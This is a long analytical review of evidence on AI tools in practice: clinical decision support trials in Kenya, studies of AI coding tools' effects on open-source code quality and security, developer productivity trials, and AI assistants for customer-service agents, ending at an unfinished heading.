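OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked for the company, which also selected the reviewers. Random assignment and blinding limit how much the company's involvement could have biased the result, but independent replication was still needed.

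### Training, coaching and a faster interface

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically but made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last comment was still a serious warning. It could calculate this share for the comparison group too, because the tool also ran during their visits without showing clinicians its output. In the first weeks, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups.

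Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system gave feedback too slowly for many of them. They cut the average response time to under three seconds and adjusted the prompts to avoid needless warnings. From March, they also coached the AI group, presented good users as examples and showed each clinician how they ranked among their colleagues. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

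The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% to 13% over the same period, though the increase could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). More importantly, the comparison group received no such coaching, so the 13% is the combined effect of AI Consult and a campaign to get people to use it, which included advice to write up visits as they happened. A clinic that only installed the software might see a smaller benefit.

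Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the model's first comment was red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, the opposite of the loss of skill that researchers suspected among Polish endoscopists. But the model's comments are based only on what a clinician has typed, so the clinicians may have learned to examine patients better, to write notes in a way that avoids red comments, or both.

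### When better notes look like better care

Like the model, the reviewers saw only the notes and never the patient. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other.

Two clinicians might each give an antibiotic to a child with pneumonia. One writes "cough and fever", and the other also records fast breathing and crackling lungs. A reviewer may mark the first prescription as unjustified and the second as correct, although both children received the same care.

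This documentation bias could account for the whole result. Suppose clinicians choose the wrong treatment in 40% of visits, with or without AI, and reviewers spot every one of these errors. Reviewers also wrongly mark some correct treatments as errors because the notes don't explain them, in 28% of correctly treated visits without AI and 16% with it:

without AI: 40% + (60% × 28%) = 56.8%

with AI: 40% + (60% × 16%) = 49.6%

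The apparent reduction is 13%, the same as the study found, and no patient received better treatment.

Some of the real results fit this explanation. The largest reduction was in history-taking errors, which depend most directly on what the clinician writes down. The reductions in treatment and history-taking errors were also larger in GPT-4.1's ratings than in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have arisen because a language model had already checked the AI group's notes, so clinicians had in effect been writing for a similar grader.

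Fuller notes can also bias the result in the opposite direction by revealing mistakes. For example, if a clinician records that a patient is pregnant, reviewers can see that a prescription was unsafe. The thousands of warnings about missed tests and unsuitable drugs also probably improved more than the notes. Reviewers could separate better care from better notes by judging recordings of visits, or by sending in actors with a known set of symptoms. They could also count outcomes that don't depend on the notes, as the next trial did.

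### The follow-up trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult's effect on patients' health in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Staff who didn't know each patient's group telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged the reported events.

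Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Adjustment rarely reverses the direction of a result in a randomised trial. It probably did so here because randomising 103 clinicians doesn't guarantee a similar mix of clinics in each group. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied most of the AI group, the raw figures would make AI look worse than it was. The within-clinic estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one, but it is still compatible with no effect.

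The trial was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it would probably have missed a 13% drop in failures, even though treatment errors fell by that much. Some of the control group may also have used AI Consult during the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and kept habits they learned from it. Fourteen days may also be too short for the harm from a missed diagnosis to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A child sent home with such a defect might well have seemed no worse two weeks later.

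Reviewers again preferred the AI group's records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Documentation bias is at least as serious a concern here, because clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into their notes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* overstates this evidence, since the reviewers judged decisions as described in the notes.

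Antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group, with an interval from 4 to 25 cents, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Spending is harder to improve just by writing more, so this difference suggests that the tool changed some prescriptions as well as the notes. However, the researchers chose this analysis after the trial and found no improvement in antibiotic use among patients with fever.

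The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. No serious harm was traced to the tool, but the trial could not have detected a small increase in rare harms, because only 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalized. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

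### What malpractice claims could add

Of the records in these studies, Penda's own safety reports come closest to a record of serious harm. During the 2025 study, staff filed seven reports about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Given the number of visits, the rate of reports with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the rate without it to five times that rate. Each group had one death that reviewers thought might have been prevented if the clinician had seen and followed the tool's warnings. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

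Malpractice claims could supply far more cases, because insurers collect them from thousands of clinicians over many years. A claim usually begins with an injured patient, so it doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing a mistake in the notes. Claims also record how serious the harm was and what it cost. Researchers could compare the number of claims per visit or per insured clinician before and after clinics adopted a tool, then subtract the change at clinics that hadn't adopted it.

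The difficulty is that malpractice claims can take years to resolve. The law often allows two or three years to sue, sometimes counted from when the patient discovered the injury, and usually longer for children. Suppose a doctor using an AI assistant misses a tumour in 2025. The patient may learn of it in 2027, sue in 2028 and settle in 2030. By then the clinic will probably have changed models several times.

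The delay can also bias a comparison. In late 2026, visits from 2020 have had six years to produce claims, while visits from 2025 have had less than two. Counting all claims to date would make almost any recent tool look safe. Researchers would need to count only claims made within a fixed period after each visit, such as 18 months, which would miss later claims.

Malpractice claims are also subject to documentation bias. Most injured patients never sue, and lawyers decide which cases to take partly by reading the notes. If an assistant produces fuller notes, doctors may find it easier to defend their decisions, and claims could fall even if injuries do not. But the software also logs its warnings. If a doctor dismissed a red alert an hour before a patient collapsed, that record is valuable evidence for the patient's lawyer. The same tool could therefore prevent injuries and still increase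 the share that lead to a claim.

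## AI coding tools in open-source projects

Open-source software projects publish their development records. Many keep their code on GitHub, a website that stores every change, or "commit", with its date and author. Researchers can therefore follow thousands of projects month by month without requesting data. But the records don't reliably show who used AI, and they don't include the number of people or companies that faulty code harmed.

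### Dating adoption from a settings file

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant that can edit many files, run programs and fix its own errors while a developer supervises. Developers can give it standing instructions in a settings file, and some save that file with the project's code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats the date such a file was first committed as the date the project adopted Cursor.

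The researchers found these files in 3,306 projects and kept the 806 with at least 10 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark), which removes most toy and spam projects. They then matched these with similar projects that never adopted Cursor, using a propensity score that included each project's age and its activity in each of the previous six months, so that growing projects would be matched with each other. Matched projects also had to share a main programming language. The resulting comparison group had 1,380 projects. The match was imperfect, since adopting projects were on average 496 days old at adoption and the comparison projects were 681 days old.

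A settings file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but the whole team may not have used it or kept using it. The study therefore estimates the effect of adopting the tool, which is closer to the effect of having access to it than to the effect of using it. In projects where the people who edited the file also wrote at least 80% of the commits, warnings and complexity rose more, as we would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

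### Comparing projects that adopted at different times

The simplest difference-in-differences calculation needs a single adoption date, but these projects adopted Cursor in different months. An older regression method pools all the dates and so partly uses early adopters as controls for later ones. If Cursor is still making the early adopters' code more complex, the regression subtracts that increase from the estimated effect on later adopters.

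He and colleagues avoided this by estimating the normal pattern only from months without Cursor:

expected outcome = project's usual level + general level that month + adjustments for size, age and activity

They fitted this model to the controls and to the adopters' earlier months, then used it to predict the adopters' later months. The effect is the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. For example, if a project scored 100 for complexity before adoption and comparable projects then grew by 10%, the model would predict 110. An actual score of 154 would be 40% above the prediction, so the effect would be 40%.

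The study measured output by commits and lines of code added. To measure quality, it used a program that checks code without running it and warns about problems ranging from badly named variables to security holes. The program also scores complexity, which rises with nested loops and conditions that make code hard to follow. The table gives the average changes after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The last column gives estimates from a second method.

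| Outcome | Main estimate | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (−6 to +12) | −1% (−13 to +14) |
| Lines added | +29% (+4 to +58) | +54% (+14 to +108) |
| Warnings | +30% (+18 to +44) | −10% (−30 to +14) |
| Complexity | +42% (+27 to +57) | −4% (−23 to +20) |

In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, but this gain in output disappeared after two months. In the main estimate, warnings and complexity stayed high.

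That persistence is not very surprising, because lines added are counted afresh each month, whereas warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase. Warnings introduced during a two-month burst of code remain in the total until somebody fixes them, even if all later code is flawless.

### Why a project may adopt Cursor just as it speeds up

Teams often adopt new tools around the time their pace of work changes. A developer who has just decided to rewrite an old program may install Cursor that week, or a new contributor may introduce it. In both cases, the project would have produced more code even without Cursor.

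The dating method makes this worse, because a project can be counted as adopting Cursor only in a month when somebody commits a file. Adopters are therefore always active in their first month, while a control may be idle. When He and colleagues kept only months with at least one commit, or at least ten, the estimates weakened but the pattern remained.

The months before adoption provide a partial test of whether adopters and controls were on parallel trends. If adopters were already pulling away, Cursor can't explain all of the later gap. The study found no significant divergence from six months to two months before adoption. This is evidence against a gradual acceleration, but not against a burst that began in the month of adoption or the month before. The test left out that earlier month, when developers might already have been trying the tool.

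The second estimation method raises more doubt about the increases in warnings and complexity. It calculates a separate effect for each group of projects that adopted in the same month, then averages those effects. It also shows a rise in lines added, but no rise in warnings or complexity. He and colleagues suggest that the monthly groups were too small for precise estimates. But imprecision can't fully explain the difference, because the two methods' intervals don't overlap for either warnings or complexity.

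The two methods also use different baselines. The main one compares adopters with all their earlier months, and the second with a single month shortly before adoption. If Cursor had no effect, but adopters' complexity grew 4% a month faster than the controls' throughout, perhaps because the adopters were younger, comparing the six months after adoption with the average of the six months before would show a rise of about 27%. Comparing them with just the last month before adoption would show about 15%. Unequal growth would therefore inflate both estimates, but the main one more. He et al. advise caution about their results on quality.

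### More code or worse code?

A count of warnings has the same weakness as a count of crashes without mileage. A project that doubles in size will usually collect more warnings, even if its code is no worse. The main estimate adjusts for lines of code, but He and colleagues still attribute much of the increase in warnings to larger codebases. In another model, they also held the previous month's warnings or complexity constant, and found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 42% because it excludes any increase that had built up by the previous month.

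A fairer measure is complexity per function (a small named unit of code). Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Code Complexity from Newcomer Participation*, found 1,888 projects that had adopted Cursor, Claude Code or a similar tool, but only 603 had a genuine record from before adoption. In Python code, complexity per function rose by about 11%, a quarter of the earlier estimate. On a simpler measure that counts the separate paths through a function, the rise across all languages was 3% to 4%. The sample changed as well as the measure, so the smaller figure isn't purely a correction for size, but it is still a better guide to how much harder each piece of code became to read.

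### Autonomous agents and written instructions

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex can write a whole feature and submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers accept or reject. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the Cursor study's method to these agents and dated adoption from the first pull request that carried an agent's name or signature. It separated projects with no sign of earlier AI use from projects that already had settings files for an AI code editor.

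| Outcome | Agent was the first AI tool | AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

In the second group, only the increase in complexity was statistically significant. That group had 117 adopters and 73 controls, compared with 401 adopters and 606 controls in the first.

A project may get most of the extra speed from its first AI tool, or the maintainers of projects with earlier AI use may have been slower to accept changes, since those projects also had far more stars and pull requests. The complexity of those projects was already significantly raised two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that unless people were using it unnoticed, but the AI editor is another possible cause.

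The rule for choosing adopters probably also exaggerates the gain in output. A project counted as an adopter only if it had at least 10 agent pull requests, so one that became inactive after two was excluded. The controls had no such requirement. This is a form of the immortal time problem, with a project's continued activity in place of a driver's survival.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the same adopters by whether they had saved instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them, and warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

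The evidence that a page of instructions halves the damage is weak. Both complexity estimates are imprecise, and a rough test of the difference between them gives a p-value of about 0.2. Timing is a larger problem, because only 3.8% of these projects with instructions had committed them before the month in which they adopted an agent. The comparison understates the benefit of instructions if teams wrote them because the agent had produced poor code, and overstates it if they wrote them because the agent was working well enough to justify the effort. Careful teams may also write more instructions and review code more strictly. The researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

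*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), a simpler before-and-after study, found no decline in code quality and no sustained gain in productivity after projects adopted AI.

### AI use that the records miss

All these studies assume that the controls aren't using AI, or at least aren't changing how much they use it. This is hard to check because a project's history doesn't show when somebody has copied code from a chatbot.

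If Cursor raises complexity by 40%, and half the controls adopt an equally powerful tool undetected at the same time, the controls' average rises by 20%. The measured effect is then 1.4 ÷ 1.2, an increase of only 17%. Undetected adoption shrinks the estimate whether the true effect is good or bad. Controls that used the same amount of AI throughout bias the estimate less, because difference-in-differences subtracts anything that stays constant.

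He and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with ordinary practice, which already included some AI. They found possible traces of other AI tools in 382 of the adopting projects. The estimated effects were larger in the other adopting projects, as we would expect if earlier AI use made Cursor's effect look smaller.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories for agents' account names, signatures in commit messages, tags on authors' names and settings files. In data up to late 2025, it found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching only for Claude Code's account name would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The larger count is still a minimum, because an unknown number of commits carried no trace of the agent.

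Searching commits turns up different agents than searching pull requests. Codex had only 843 identifiable commits but 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset, where Claude Code had 5,137. Codex's commit count is low partly because projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which erases the agent's name. A search of pull requests missed 79% of the projects where Claude Code was identifiable from commits. Unless researchers search both commits and pull requests, they can mistake a project full of AI-written code for a control.

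The search method can change what kind of work an agent appears to do. Devin leaves traces in both pull requests and commits. New features made up 45% of its classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. A researcher comparing agents' work with human work could therefore conclude from the pull requests that Devin adds features more often than it fixes bugs, and from the commits that it does the opposite.

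Unassisted controls are also getting harder to find. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes coding agents as already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects, with a significant amount of their activity still undetected. Researchers who studied emergency braking had a similar shortage of unequipped cars, but they knew which cars lacked the system.

### From a warning to an incident

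Warnings and complexity are surrogate outcomes, several steps away from harm. A warning is a program's report of a possible problem, and many warnings concern style. A vulnerability is a real security flaw, but many vulnerabilities are in code that no attacker can reach. An exploited vulnerability is one that an attacker has used. An outage is a period when a service stops working, which can result from an attack or an ordinary bug.

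He and colleagues looked at which warnings became more common in a sample from the adopting projects. The table gives the average number of new warnings per project per month for some of their 20 categories.

| Type of warning | Before Cursor | After Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Naming conventions | 12.2 | 33.5 |
| Code style | 14.5 | 29.3 |
| Complexity | 7.6 | 22.9 |
| Logic errors | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Security | 1.8 | 3.8 |

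New warnings rose by about 112 a month across all categories, but only 2 of those were security warnings. Badly named variables dominated the total, so it can't show whether software became more dangerous. The number of security warnings doubled, which would matter more if it held up. But the study used a convenience sample with no control group, so growth in the projects could explain the increase.

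The surrogates can also give conflicting results. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular Python projects and that received no comments. Complexity rose in 37% of them and fell in 3%, but 98.5% left the number of vulnerabilities detectable by a security scanner unchanged. That is mildly reassuring, but people may be less likely to comment on simple changes than on risky ones, and scanners miss many flaws. The study also had no human pull requests for comparison, so it can't show whether the remaining 1.5% is high or low.

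Later repairs are a slightly more direct measure of harm. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The rate for OpenHands, another agent, was higher than for humans. In the same study, when humans fixed a bug, the previous change to the affected file came from Claude Code only a third as often as its share of commits would predict.

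This suggests that AI commits do not cause more bugs, but there are at least two other explanations. AI-written code is newer on average, so people have had less time to find its faults. And the count includes only fixes by humans, so a bug that Claude Code introduced and later repaired would not appear.

Laboratory experiments can show how agents might make software less secure, but not how often this happens. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same programming task in two versions of a project, one with secure examples nearby and one with insecure examples. Across 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions averaged about 35 percentage points lower with the insecure examples. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the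 time. The tests included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If agents behave this way in ordinary work, their effect on security depends heavily on the existing code, and an average over all projects could hide serious harm in badly maintained ones.

### What security advisories can attribute to AI

A security advisory is a public notice of a known vulnerability, usually with a link to the commit that fixed it. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for signs of AI in the advisories that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026. They found 469 advisories with a possible link to a coding agent, 49 of which described critical vulnerabilities.

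AI is linked to the repair of these 469 flaws, not to their origin, so an agent may have helped to remove a mistake that a person made years earlier. In 448 cases the evidence was a credit to an agent in the repair commit, and in the other 21 it was only an AI instruction or settings file in the project. To attribute the flaw itself, researchers would have to trace the faulty lines to the commit that introduced them and then find out who or what wrote it. The census shows that this second step often fails.

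The total number of advisories is also a poor measure of harm. GitHub's database contains 10,492 reviewed advisories from 2026 up to that date, compared with about 3,400 to 3,700 for each of the three previous years. This increase alone does not show that AI-written code is causing more harm.

Better bug-finding could produce the same increase in advisories without any new flaws. For example, people might find 50 of a program's 1,000 undiscovered vulnerabilities in a year. If an AI tool helps them find 200 instead, the number of advisories quadruples, although the program has no more flaws than before. The program becomes safer once developers fix those 200. This detection bias may be severe because the same companies' models both write code and search it for flaws.

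Researchers could compare old and new code more fairly by dating each vulnerability from when it was introduced rather than when it was reported. They would also have to allow the same amount of time for flaws to be found in each, and do the same amount of searching. The searching is hard to keep equal when the tools for finding flaws improve every few months.

None of these studies measures break-ins, outages or insurance claims. A cyber-insurance claim would at least record a financial loss, as a collision claim does, but the loss would be hard to trace to AI. An insured company runs software written by hundreds of outside developers, and a claim may result from a stolen password rather than a flaw in the code. Insurers would need to record which flaw caused the loss and which commit introduced it.

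### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, the Italian government banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. Programmers didn't choose the date, so changes in their workload can't explain who lost access. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare GitHub users in Italy with those in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban.

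*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output after the ChatGPT ban, apart from small declines in routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers produced more work, and of higher quality. They were about 10% more likely to show any output on GitHub in the two business days after the ban.

Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on poor answers from an early chatbot. They may also have set aside the tasks they wanted help with and finished easier ones. Two days is too short to test these explanations, and far too short for vulnerabilities to be discovered. The ban also removed only one tool, and some people may have got around it. An earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), examines both how users adapted and what they produced. The result therefore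 concerns a brief loss of access to a 2023 chatbot and provides little evidence about today's agents.

### When developers won't work without AI

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so their estimates were a poor substitute for measurement.

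METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made recruitment harder too.

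Random assignment can't correct this selection, because it happens before tasks are randomised. For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks, and AI might halve the time needed for four of them but not speed up the other six. Using AI would then save 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If the developer submits only the other six tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial would find no benefit. Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one completed none of those tasks.

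METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Both of its trials measured time, but the same design could measure safety if researchers followed the code from each task and counted the flaws later found in it. The trial would have to be much larger, because if one task in a hundred introduced a vulnerability, 246 tasks would produce only two or three.

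## An AI assistant for customer-service agents

A company that gives an AI assistant to its customer-service agents knows which agents had it, when they got it, and how long each conversation took, whereas researchers who study open-source code often have to guess who used AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) uses such records from a large American software company.

The agents, most of whom worked in offices in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small US businesses by text chat. The assistant, which ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, processed each chat as it happened and suggested replies and links to help pages. Customers never saw the suggestions. Agents could edit or ignore them, and on average followed 38% of them.

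### Who got the assistant first

The records cover 5,172 agents and 3 million chats between September 2019 and June 2021. During that time 1,636 agents received the assistant, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter.

Agents had to attend a three-hour online training session before they could use the assistant. Only two employees of the AI supplier ran these sessions, and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Office managers decided which agents attended which session. According to the supplier's employees, managers spread each team across several sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. Two people doing the same job in the same office could therefore get the assistant months apart. The average share of a team's agents who had it rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

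This staggered rollout allows a difference-in-differences comparison with the agents still waiting and those who never got the assistant.

The managers didn't choose agents at random, though. Before getting the assistant, the agents they chose resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. That gap alone wouldn't bias the estimate, but the estimate would be too high if managers had picked agents who were about to improve. Without AI, new agents improve from about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 over eight to ten months. Adjusting for months in the job reduced the estimated gain from 0.37 problems an hour to 0.30.

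Brynjolfsson and colleagues also estimated the effect using the date when the first person on each agent's team got the assistant, instead of the agent's own start date. The team date depended less on a manager's view of any individual, so if managers had favoured agents who were about to improve, this estimate should have been smaller. It was larger, at 0.55. This result is more reassuring about the direction of the effect than about its size.

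### What changed

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Typical level | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 2.0 | +0.30 (0.24 to 0.37) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (−4.5 to −3.0) |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (−0.4 to +3.0) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | −0.1 (−1.1 to +0.9) |
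| Customer sentiment, from −1 to 1 | 0.14 | +0.18 (0.15 to 0.20) |
| Chats with a request for a manager | 3.8% | −0.9 points (−1.3 to −0.5) |

Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour, almost entirely because they worked faster and handled more chats at once. The satisfaction score hardly changed. This score is the share of surveyed customers who would recommend the agent minus the share who would not. The resolution and satisfaction figures cover only a little over half of the monthly records, because subcontractors did not collect them consistently.

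The effect varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and had slightly lower resolution rates and satisfaction scores. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents may have accepted passable suggestions when they would have written something better themselves.

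Regression to the mean could produce part of this pattern, since agents ranked lowest on recent results tend to recover. A randomised trial avoids this problem because weak agents in both groups should recover equally. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 5,940 fairly new agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Weaker agents also gained the most in this trial, but among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem.

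Customers also became more polite to the software company's agents, with the tone of their messages, as scored by a language model, improving by about half a standard deviation. Requests for a manager fell by 23% relative to the average of 3.8% in the results table, or by 15% relative to the baseline of about 6% in the text. The researchers had no data on how often a manager actually took over.

### When the software went down

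The assistant sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed it. Normally 30% to 40% of chats received no suggestions, but that morning the share rose to almost 100%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether agents had learned anything from the assistant by comparing the length of agents' chats during the largest outages with their length before agents had the assistant. If the suggestions alone had changed the length of chats, chats during outages should have returned to their old length.

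When the assistant was down, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than they had been before they started using it, but agents who had used it for three months were. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The pattern is consistent with agents learning from the assistant, but those who chose to follow its suggestions may also have been keener to improve in other ways.

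The size of the effect is also suspicious. Chats were roughly 15% to 25% shorter during outages, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Losing the assistant can hardly have made agents faster, so either the difference is noise or the chats during outages were different. For instance, an outage could affect only agents who logged in after a crash, and they may have been working different shifts from colleagues who were already signed in. The researchers acknowledge that outages were "not necessarily random".

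Chat length was also the only main outcome they could measure during outages, because they had no resolution data for individual chats. Length alone doesn't measure the quality of an answer, since a chat may be short because the agent answered well or because the agent was careless.

### Harms that a resolved chat can hide

A customer-service agent can do harm by giving wrong advice about money or legal rights, unfairly refusing a refund, exposing personal data, or making it so hard to get help that the customer gives up. *Generative AI at Work* studies productivity, and its outcomes would not capture most of these harms.

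Wrong advice is a serious risk at this company because payroll, taxes and account access made up half of all chats. If an agent tells a business owner to enter a payroll tax incorrectly, the owner may thank the agent and the company may record the problem as resolved, months before the penalty arrives. Some owners also asked how to deduct child support from an employee's wages, and a mistake there would hurt the employee or the child rather than the owner.

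Even if the company recorded every serious error as an unresolved chat, the study could easily miss an increase. If errors doubled from 1 chat in 500 to 1 in 250, the resolution rate would fall by only 0.2 points, and the interval for that rate is more than 3 points wide.

Unfair refusals are more likely to show up, because an angry customer may swear, give a bad score or ask for a manager. But the supplier had trained the assistant to favour sympathetic replies, and a kindly worded refusal may persuade a customer to accept a wrong decision. Customers can ask for a manager to try to get such a decision reversed, so fewer requests could mean either that agents gave better answers or that fewer customers challenged bad ones.

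None of the outcomes would reveal that an agent had shown one customer's data to another customer. The researchers also dropped chats with only one message from the customer or the agent, which is sensible for measuring productivity but removes the customers who gave up soonest.

Alibaba's trial had a somewhat better measure, whether the customer returned with the same problem within three days. Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.04 on a five-point scale and cut the share of ratings that were one or two by 1.2 percentage points, from about 35%. It had no detectable effect on repeat contacts, which followed 38% of chats, so there is no sign that it solved more of the customers' problems.

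### When the easy cases go to the chatbot

When a chatbot answers customers directly, there is no agent to catch its mistakes. Companies usually give chatbots easier work than human staff, so comparing their complaint rates can mislead.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 enquiries a month, of which 8,000 are easy and 2,000 are hard. Easy enquiries lead to a complaint 1% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, whether a person or a chatbot answers. The company then gives 6,000 of the easy ones to a chatbot.

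| | Easy | Hard | Complaints | Complaint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the chatbot | 8,000 | 2,000 | 280 | 2.8% |
| Chatbot | 6,000 | 0 | 60 | 1.0% |
| Staff, after the chatbot | 2,000 | 2,000 | 220 | 5.5% |

The chatbot's complaint rate is 82% lower than the staff's, although it is no better than they are at answering any type of enquiry. The staff's rate has nearly doubled, and a manager who saw only that figure might think they had become careless. The company's overall rate is still 280 complaints per 10,000 enquiries, so comparing that rate before and after the chatbot's introduction avoids these misreadings. Standardising by difficulty can't fully replace that comparison, because the chatbot answered no hard enquiries.

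Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied another Alibaba trial. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 647 workers either to supervise an AI agent that talked to customers or to answer every chat themselves. It labelled chats in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for AI, so the researchers could compare similar chats across the groups. Only 5.8% were suitable, so the agent attempted a small and unusually standard part of the work.

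On those chats, ratings were 0.41 points lower in the AI group. Repeat contacts within seven days did not change significantly. The workers had more time for their other chats, where ratings rose by 0.09 points.

The researchers also looked at chats in which the software called in a worker because the customer seemed frustrated. The repeat-contact rate was 6 percentage points higher after these chats than after similar chats handled by people. This comparison is much weaker because it compares AI chats that had gone badly with human chats that may have gone well. Some of those customers would probably have been frustrated with a person too. The 0.41-point drop doesn't have this problem because it was calculated from every suitable chat.

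### Customers who leave and companies that change

Customers who abandon a chat usually don't complain. Suppose a company wrongly refuses refunds to 100 people, and 20 of them would complain. If a chatbot frustrates half of those 20 into giving up before they find the complaint form, complaints fall to 10, even though the company has still wrongly refused 100 refunds. Counting repeat contacts doesn't solve this, because people who give up never contact the company again, so they look like customers whose problems were solved.

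Ratings have a similar gap, because customers rated only 17% of chats in the trial of the AI agent. The share was similar in both groups, which is somewhat reassuring, but the kinds of customers who left ratings could still differ between the groups.

Companies also tend to change other things when they introduce a chatbot. A company might launch one in March, cut its telephone staff the same month, and shorten its refund period in April. If complaints then rise, a comparison with other companies can't separate the three causes. Introducing the chatbot in some regions first would help, provided the refund rules changed everywhere at once. The staff cuts are harder to classify. If the company made them because it had a chatbot, a regulator may reasonably count the longer telephone queues as part of the chatbot's effect.

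### One proven harm

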